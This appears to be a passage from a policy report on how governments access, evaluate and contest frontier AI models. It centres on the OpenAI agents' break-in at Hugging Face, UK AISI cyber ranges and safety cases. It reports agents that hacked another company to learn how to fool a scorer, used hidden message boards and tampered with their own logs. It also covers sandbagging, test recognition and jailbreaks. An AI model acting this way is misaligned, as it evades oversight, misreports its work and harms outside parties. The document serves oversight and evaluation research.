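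In November the Commission requested more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

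Four months into enforcement, the inquiry into these incidents still rested on the companies' written answers. Those answers carry more weight than voluntary statements because a false one can lead to a fine, but the threat works only if somebody can tell that an answer is false. In November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

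The companies may also have a legal defence. The AI Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and it exempts research activities. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers say the Act does not cover them. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

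The facts of the OpenAI case partly support both readings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. If the Act covers only models on the market, it probably does not cover that prototype. But about 5 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Sol is harder to treat as pure research, although OpenAI was testing it with some safeguards off. The damage also occurred on another company's computers. The choice of reading will affect far more than these two cases, because developers run their most capable models internally first. If the AI Office can inspect only products, it will learn about a dangerous model after the riskiest period has begun.

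### Executive Order 14409

The United States has taken nearly the opposite approach, relying on early access that the government has no power to require. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, is the basis of the unpublished voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It calls for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials judge the models against a classified benchmark.

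Access before release is valuable because a problem is much easier to fix while only the developer has the model. However, developers can offer less than the thirty-day maximum, and even thirty days is short if testers want to fine-tune the model or study its internals. Because the framework is secret, outsiders also do not know which of the seven levels of access developers provide. Testers could truthfully say they had "pre-release access" whether they had the unfiltered model or an ordinary account. This makes their results open to Casper and colleagues' objection that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had.

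Critics also object that one agency both sets the standard and applies it. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, the officials who chose it are the people best placed to notice, because the outside scientists who would normally catch such a mistake cannot examine a classified test. Keeping the questions secret is justified, since attackers could learn from a public benchmark for weapons or hacking, and developers could train their models to pass it. Those reasons do much less to justify hiding the rules on who gets access, for how long, and what happens after a bad result.

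American officials can compel answers in other ways. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence in August as part of an investigation into the break-in, and California has since sued the company. These general law-enforcement tools tend to be used after something has gone wrong, and state lawyers who obtain a large technical archive still need people who can understand it.

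### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face incident came from METR, a private research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had no legal powers, and the three worked at OpenAI's invitation. They spent six days on its premises between 29 July and 16 August and published on 26 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

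Much of what the investigators received is near the bottom of the table. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters because the filters kept interfering with the analysis.

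Access improved during the work. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied a selection of about 285 transcripts. In its draft reports, METR noted the gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check how complete this collection was, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Any inspector who depends on a company to select the evidence could use the same check.

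METR's investigation changed the public account of the attack's scale and motive. OpenAI had already revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure of about 700 attacking agents with the one or two in earlier accounts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* recounts that OpenAI said in July that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scoring worked so that they could fool it.

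Logs of internal use are usually the best evidence of what a model did, but the model may have altered them. METR found that some of the agents under investigation had tampered with the record of their own actions, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. It set the period at 26 June to 13 July and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added itself. According to METR, agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR could not investigate either. It also could not examine the safeguards, OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Axios reports that OpenAI itself found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses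 in their surroundings. This may be the most important fact about the incident, but METR could neither confirm nor dispute it.

The investigators also could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but not test whether it would do the same under other conditions. They had to ask OpenAI for each dataset because they could not search its systems themselves. The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. METR found that it made errors and described the agents too charitably, and said that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the model.

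OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the text, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls during editing, though they stood by their conclusions.

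*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* could fairly be described as an independent analysis of the questions OpenAI agreed to. It was not fully independent, because METR did not choose its own questions. One reader, commenting on the version on the web forum LessWrong, argued that nobody could call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite METR back. That goes too far, because METR reached and published findings that were awkward for the company.

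The episode also shows the advantages of voluntary access. METR was inside the company 16 days after the attack ended, and published within about six weeks. OpenAI's staff explained things and found extra data, whereas a company that expected a fine might have let its lawyers respond. The AI Office, which had far stronger formal powers, was still reading written replies in December. A government could try to get the benefits of both approaches by agreeing on access in advance and using compulsion only for what the company leaves out. In this case, that would have included information about events before and after the period METR examined, the training records, and the model itself.

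### Whistleblowers

METR spoke to OpenAI's researchers with the company's approval. Employees can also report to the authorities without that approval, and they may know of things that no inspector would think to ask for. Their reports are especially useful for models that a company uses only internally.

The AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers in August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that people who work with AI developers can use the Whistleblower Tool to report possible violations securely, and that the office will keep the information confidential. Companies that build products on another developer's model have a separate channel.

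Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the Hugging Face incident had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. It is unclear when those researchers first noticed. But if any of them knew in the spring and was worried, officials could have learned of the behaviour from a confidential report while the problem was still confined to the company.

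A tip is weaker evidence than a log or a test. An employee usually sees one part of a project, may misunderstand the rest, and may have a grievance. Confidentiality can also fail, because the company can guess who reported a fact that only five people knew. The EU tool takes reports of possible violations of the AI Act, but how the Act applies to research inside laboratories is disputed, so a researcher who sees something alarming in a test cannot be sure that it counts as a violation.

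A tip is most useful to officials who have the power to follow it up. If the AI Office knows that a particular internal report exists, it can request the report under Article 91. The developer must then hand it over or risk a fine for an incomplete answer, without knowing how much the office has already heard.

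## Evaluation: turning access into evidence

Officials who have obtained a developer's files and an unfiltered version of its model still have to find out whether the developer's claims are true. Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure the results are useful.

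A finding about a model supports a claim only if testers would probably have found something different had the claim been false. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that a model can help an amateur make a chemical weapon. They run a test that a harmless model would always pass, and the model passes. If a dangerous model would pass 80 percent of the time, the officials should lower their estimate only to 44 percent. With the same access, they might have run a test that a dangerous model would pass only 5 percent of the time, and a pass would then have justified lowering their estimate to about 5 percent.

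The distinction between access and evidence matters less when a test finds a problem, because even in a casual test, one usable answer refutes the claim that the system won't give any. Access alone therefore helps officials find problems much more than it helps them establish that there are none.

### From a feared harm to a published result

An evaluation has to link a harm that nobody can safely try out to something testers can measure. The table lists the steps of the uplift test for the chemical weapon claim.

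| Step | What evaluators might settle on |
|---|---|
| Harm | An amateur poisons a crowd |
| Ability | Giving amateurs practical help that they could not easily find elsewhere |
| Task | Making a harmless substance that presents similar difficulties |
| Elicitation | A model without filters, lessons in using it, and plenty of time |
| Baseline | A second group of amateurs with only the internet |
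| Repeated runs | Enough amateurs in each group for luck to even out |
| Inference | A judgement on whether success with the harmless substance would carry over to the weapon |
| Report | The difference between the groups, its margin of error, and the test conditions |

Evaluations of hacking ability follow the same steps, and UK AISI has published more detail about them. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, turns the fear of catastrophic cyberattacks into testable abilities. It classes a model as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. These definitions still leave a lot to judgement, such as how well protected a target has to be.

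The task then has to represent the ability being tested. In the simplest hacking tasks, called capture-the-flag challenges, the model must find a hidden piece of text in a vulnerable system. UK AISI has reported results on 70 narrow tasks, some suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge and others that need a specialist. But each tests a skill in isolation, and a real attack can take dozens of steps across many computers. UK AISI therefore also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges.

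UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from two ranges. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range about industrial control systems. It got stuck among the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about the ability the range was meant to test.

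Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation is one of the easiest ways to get a falsely reassuring result. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the American consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness (software that organises a model's work and gives it tools) then closed the gap between it and the other models. An official who read only the first result would have concluded that 17 of the 18 models posed no such threat.

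Testers also limit how long a model may work, usually in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On the ranges, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. On the 70 narrow tasks, the limit was 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A low limit makes it affordable to compare many models, but the results then reflect what an attacker with a small budget could do.

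Testers who give a model enough hints end up measuring their own skill, so more elicitation is not always better. The right amount depends on whom the government is worried about. A foreign intelligence service would build good harnesses and pay for long runs, while a teenager probably wouldn't.

A score also needs a baseline. UK AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. It uses similar estimates to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too.

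An earlier model is a cheaper baseline than a human. The security company Irregular used one in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compares that model with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. This is clear progress, but the older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so either the results are noisy or Irregular's labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

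Testers repeat each task because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, a team that tried only once would have had a 70 percent chance of seeing it fail. The three successes show that the model can complete the task, but even ten attempts measure its success rate poorly, since the result is compatible with any rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

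Drawing conclusions about the real world from test results relies most on judgement. From the April test, UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. Governments can also learn from real use. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes work to apply frontier models safely to the cyber defence of public bodies. This work may reveal strengths and weaknesses that a simulation leaves out.

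An evaluation report should state which version of the model the evaluators tested, with which safeguards, how much they spent on each attempt, how many attempts they made and what went wrong. Without these facts, a reader cannot tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limited ability or inadequate testing.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A model may be able to do something dangerous without tending to do it, and its safeguards may or may not stop a person who asks for it, so evaluators need separate tests for capability, tendency and safeguards.

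In a test of ability, evaluators ask for the dangerous behaviour outright, remove any obstacles to it and record how well the model performs. In a test of tendency, they give the model an ordinary goal and observe which methods it uses. Better elicitation improves tests of ability but can invalidate tests of tendency, because a model that misbehaves after heavy prompting may only be following instructions.

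In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into imitation open-source projects. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. Because testers choose how much a scenario tempts the model, the 29.2 percent figure isn't the rate to expect in real tasks. It is more useful for comparing models in the same scenarios.

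Evaluators test safeguards by switching them on and trying to get past them. One measure is the share of forbidden requests that the model refuses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the hacking requests in the company's own test set, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once. The real chance could be higher or lower, since some requests may work every time and others never, and the company may close the attacker's account first.

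The time skilled testers need to defeat a safeguard is a better guide to how it would hold up against a determined attacker. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The measure also depends on the testers' skill, so a better team may need much less time to defeat the same safeguard.

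A government needs all three results because they require different responses. If a model has a dangerous ability but no tendency to use it unprompted, the main concern is people misusing it, and better safeguards against their requests would help. If the model also tends to use the ability unprompted, a filter for malicious requests will not catch that use, because it involves no malicious request.

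### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published its most demanding hacking test so far, Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Designers had planted a weak route for models to find in UK AISI's earlier ranges, but not in this one. According to the abstract of UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a way through on its own.

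The range took five months to design, build and secure. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so this was a test of their ability and not of the public product.

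| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | None | 11 of 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 runs |
| Median time per success | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per success | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With no planted route to recognise, both Astra models had to discover a weakness themselves. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

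Twelve successes in twelve attempts show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true success rate under these conditions is at least about 78 percent. For most security decisions, the difference between 78 and 100 percent hardly matters. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes UK AISI's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

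A lower token limit alone could have reversed the main finding. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its cheapest run probably used more than 20 million, judging by the cost. Under the limit of 2.5 million tokens that UK AISI applied to its 70 narrow tasks, the model would very probably have failed every time, and the report would have concluded that the model could not break the network.

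At the median cost per run, the twelve runs cost about $2,000 in total. The range itself cost more, and both Astra models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). UK AISI now knows that both models can beat Zero Energy, but it cannot use the range to measure how much harder a network they could handle.

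UK AISI also misconfigured the range's network, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they began like an attacker with a foothold inside. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside, but much better evidence that a model with a foothold can take over a well-protected network. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

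The mistake also affects how well the test supports OpenAI's rating. UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models are "Critical" for cybersecurity, in particular because the models carried out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. However, OpenAI's definition requires an attack from start to finish, and these attacks began partway in. The conclusion is still reasonable, because real attackers often start with a foothold that someone else has stolen or sold, and it is safer to rate a model too high than too low.

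Real company networks differ from Zero Energy in ways that could make an attack harder or easier. The range had automated protection but nobody watching it, so UK AISI could not learn whether a security team would have noticed the models and shut them out. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The range was smaller than most company networks, which left the models less to search. But it had no cloud services, forgotten old machines or employees to trick, which all give attackers more ways in. The models also had no internet access and no human expert to guide them.

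UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for the models' ability in this kind of environment, because better tools or a larger budget could only increase it. But the result is not a minimum success rate against real companies, since a good security team might stop most attacks. Users of the public version also face the safeguards that UK AISI removed.

The NCSC issued advice without waiting for a more precise estimate. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. This advice would be sound even if the true success rate against a defended network were a small fraction of the rate in the test. Keeping a model off the market would do much more harm if it were a mistake,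 so that decision would need better evidence about defended networks and working safeguards.

UK AISI had little time before GPT-6.2 Astra's release. It tested the model from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the system card on the 17th. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each could fit into four days only if some overlapped. A team that found the configuration error on the last day would have had no time to fix it and start again.

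### The arithmetic of a clean result

The Zero Energy result needed few runs because the models succeeded every time. A test in which nothing bad happens needs many more.

If a safeguard fails at a true rate p and test runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n runs without a failure, statisticians find the p at which this chance drops to 5 percent. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation called the rule of three.

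| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

Three hundred clean runs may be too few for a heavily used model. If it receives ten million requests a day of the kind tested, a failure rate of 1 percent would mean 100,000 failures a day, and a rate of one in 100,000 would still mean 100. Whether that is acceptable depends on the failure, since a rude answer matters little but working instructions for a weapon could matter a great deal.

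Testers can run 300,000 short questions automatically, but they cannot do the same with long tasks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time on Zero Energy, 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million and take more than 500 years, which testers would have to spread over thousands of simultaneous copies of the network. A government therefore cannot show by repetition alone that agents have a very low failure rate on long tasks.

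The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful. All the runs use the same model, and testers often repeat a small number of tasks. If a model handles one phrasing of a request safely, it will probably handle the same phrasing safely the next time, so the repeat adds little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 30 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The highest plausible failure rate then rises from 1 percent to more than 5 percent. When no run has failed, testers cannot estimate r from the results and have to assume a value.

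Agents' own behavior can also make observations depend on one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, so what one agent discovered could change what the others did. Testers who counted each of those agents as an independent observation would have greatly overstated how much evidence they had.

Even if the runs were independent, the calculation would apply only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for requests that the testers did not think of. A safeguard could fail on one request in a million overall and still fail every time on a particular strange phrasing. Once someone publishes that phrasing, the average failure rate no longer matters. This is a good reason to spend part of a testing budget on people who search for the worst case, even though their results cannot provide a failure rate.

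### Cheating and test recognition

A model can also produce a misleading score by cheating, for example by finding the answers or by fooling the program that marks its work, which METR identified as the main aim of the Hugging Face agents. Cheating makes a model look more able at the intended task than it is. Testers who simply delete the affected runs also lose evidence of a tendency to cheat.

Evaluators can keep answers and scoring code out of the model's reach, and read the records of successful runs to see how the model succeeded. Cheating is unusually hard to define in hacking tests, because the task is often to exploit a weakness that nobody intended. The models in Zero Energy started with access that the designers had not meant to give them, but using it broke no rule.

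A model that goes beyond its task can harm people outside the test. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's response to an incident in its own testing, which it had reported in August. During a hacking evaluation, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The testers had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of the work.

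Such precautions can make a test less realistic. Models without internet access cannot look up documentation or download tools, so their scores may understate what an attacker could achieve with them. The restriction is still justified, because an institute whose tests endanger the public will soon have trouble getting permission to test anything.

A different error can arise when a model can tell a test from real use, as models increasingly can. The model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a test of ability would then understate what it can do. It might also behave unusually well, and a test of tendency would then understate how often it misbehaves in real use. More runs do not solve either problem. If the model recognises the test every time, 300 clean runs only show how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

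In December 2025, UK AISI published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging, using an auditing game in which one team hides something in a model and another tries to find it. A simpler check is to train the model briefly on correct solutions and test it again. A large jump in its score may mean that it had been holding back, or that the training taught it something new. For tests of tendency, evaluators can make the scenarios more like real work and search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test.

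That search works only while the reasoning is a reliable record of what the model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in UK AISI's pre-release tests that AI models are becoming harder to oversee. Evaluators who report a clean result should therefore explain how they checked for cheating and for whether the model recognised it was being tested, and how likely those checks were to succeed.

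## Contestation: challenging a company's claims

Officials whose test results conflict with a developer's safety report can publish the results or send them to the developer privately, but neither step obliges the developer to respond. Contesting a developer's claims therefore requires laws and procedures that compel the developer to answer, as well as good tests.

### The state's challenge and the individual's

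Lawyers also use "contest" to describe an individual challenging a decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people have a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in such a decision.

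A rejected loan applicant can use these rights to dispute one decision about herself, usually with a bank or a public office. Contesting a developer's claim is broader, because the state disputes a general statement about how a model behaves, possibly before the model has harmed anyone.

An individual's right to challenge a company's claims often depends on the state's ability to assess them. In one Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data. If the credit company believed that this would expose trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see. Her right is of little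 use if nobody at the authority or court can understand that information. Engin and colleagues point out that an organisation can disclose the logic of a system without making independent verification possible. A single customer also cannot find out whether the system wrongly rejects thousands of people like her, because that requires data about them.

A government can also know a great deal about AI systems without giving the people those systems affect a way to object. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds a public agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina's rules for its own AI systems direct agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but state that they create no enforceable right. A 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about AI and let them appeal. Its 2025 replacement kept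 the appeal but dropped the notice. Someone who never learns that AI was involved is unlikely to appeal on that ground. Similarly, a state may receive a developer's safety reports but have no procedure for disputing them.

### What a challenge needs

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| A claim precise enough to be wrong | The developer can reinterpret the claim to fit any result |
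| Evidence that the developer did not select | Officials can check the developer's reasoning but not its facts |
| A rule on who must prove what | Inconclusive evidence leads to deadlock, and the model usually stays on sale |
| A forum that can compel an answer | The developer can ignore the challenge |
| A consequence for false statements | The developer loses little by exaggerating |

If a developer announces that "our safeguards block almost all dangerous requests", no evidence could refute the claim as worded. "Our safeguards" might mean those on the public chatbot or those on a version for trusted customers. "Block" might include answers that begin with a refusal and then help. "Almost all" has no number. "Dangerous requests" is the worst of these phrases, because the developer might count only the requests that its own filter flags. The filter would then have a nearly perfect record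 by definition, since any request it missed would not be counted.

A version that could turn out to be false might read:

> The current version of our public chatbot, on default settings, gives usable help with at most one in 1,000 requests for chemical weapon instructions, when outside testers write the requests and outside chemists judge the answers. A skilled team with 100 hours of access will not find a universal jailbreak.

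The second sentence is easy to refute because one universal jailbreak within the time limit is enough. To test the first, suppose testers send 3,000 independent requests. If the true failure rate is exactly one in 1,000, they should expect about three failures and would see seven or more only about 3 percent of the time. Seven failures would therefore be good evidence that the claim is false. To establish with 95 percent confidence that the claim is true, the developer would need no failures in those 3,000 requests.

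One to six failures neither establish the claim nor refute it, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If officials must show that the claim is false, the developer can keep making it after six failures, but if the developer must show that it is true, a single failure defeats it.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer can seem unfair to a careful one when the test is small. A model that fails only once in 5,000 requests has just a 55 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. A bigger test fixes this. With 30,000 requests, the developer could establish its claim with as many as 20 failures, and this model would average six. The burden also gives the developer a reason to pay for the bigger test. If its claim stood until someone disproved it, the developer would have a reason to prefer a small test.

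### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator had to set out the major hazards and how it controlled them, and the regulator had to accept the case before the installation could operate. The format puts the burden of proof on the company, which does not get permission without a convincing argument.

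The main claim for a frontier model might be that releasing it as a public chatbot will not significantly increase the risk of a chemical attack. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the safeguards withstand skilled attackers, that thieves cannot steal the weights, and that staff will notice and close a new jailbreak within hours. It would list its evidence and assumptions under each one. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest part. If the case depends on an uplift test, the reviewer might ask whether the amateurs in the test had as much time and motivation as a real attacker. A system card may instead list forty test results without explaining why they add up to an acceptable risk.

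The main objection to safety cases is that they reward persuasive writing. The author starts from the conclusion and looks for support, and a long, orderly document can make thin evidence look solid. In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that the aircraft's recent safety case, prepared by its manufacturer, BAE Systems, was full of errors and had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with about thirty years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

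The Nimrod case is strong evidence against accepting a safety case on the basis of the document alone, but not against requiring one. A regulator could require the developer to state in advance which result would make it withdraw each smaller claim. A separate team could write the opposing case, and the regulator could run its own tests on the assumptions that matter most. These checks all require expert reviewers. A government without them may be worse off with safety cases than without, because its approval would give the public unwarranted confidence.

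Developers object that if nobody can prove a model is safe, a duty to prove it amounts to a ban. For many risks, though, a large test can show that a model is "safe enough", which is a lower standard than certainty. For some catastrophic risks, science may be unable to show whether a model meets that standard, and whether the developer can release it then depends on who has the burden of proof. Legislators should assign that burden openly, because doing so is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

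### Regulators, courts and legislatures

| | Regulator's review | Court | Legislature's inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | A required report, or an official's suspicion | An alleged breach of the law | Political concern |
| Means of getting answers | Formal requests, backed by fines | Orders for documents, and sworn testimony | Summonses and public questioning |
| Technical expertise | The regulator's own staff | Rival experts chosen by the parties | Mostly outside witnesses |
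| Openness | Often confidential | Mostly public, with trade secrets sealed | Mostly public |
| Possible result | An order or a fine | A binding judgment | A report, publicity or a new law |
| Typical speed | Weeks to months | Often years | Days to months |

A regulator's review is the best place for most technical disputes, because the same people can ask a question, test the answer and ask another. But the public may never learn what they asked, and a regulator that deals with the same few companies every week can become reluctant to embarrass them.

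Legislators can raise a problem before anyone has broken a law. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions testimony to the US Congress from METR and similar groups that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. This testimony is useful for drafting a law on monitoring, but it cannot establish whether one company's monitoring worked on a particular day. That takes records and sustained questioning, and a hearing rarely allows for either.

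Courts are slow and mostly judge past conduct. By the time a judge rules on a claim about a model, the developer may have replaced the model several times. But a court can compel a company to produce its internal records and its staff to testify under oath, and neither side controls the decision. A government without an AI regulator can also go to court straight away, under laws written for other businesses.

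### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state argues that OpenAI actually broke its own internal policies, removed safeguards during testing, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

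The state is suing under two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the practices and remove the danger, repayment of money improperly obtained, surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

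The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled Californians as a violation, they would owe $5 billion.

California must prove that its account is more likely true than not, which is the ordinary civil standard. For a fraudulent practice, it must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive or that any particular person relied on the statements. The precision of the claims matters as much here as in a safety report. OpenAI can argue that a phrase such as "robust monitoring" is too vague to be false. A promise of constant oversight would be much harder to defend, because OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.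 Much of the case will therefore depend on whether OpenAI's actual words were as strong as the state's paraphrase.

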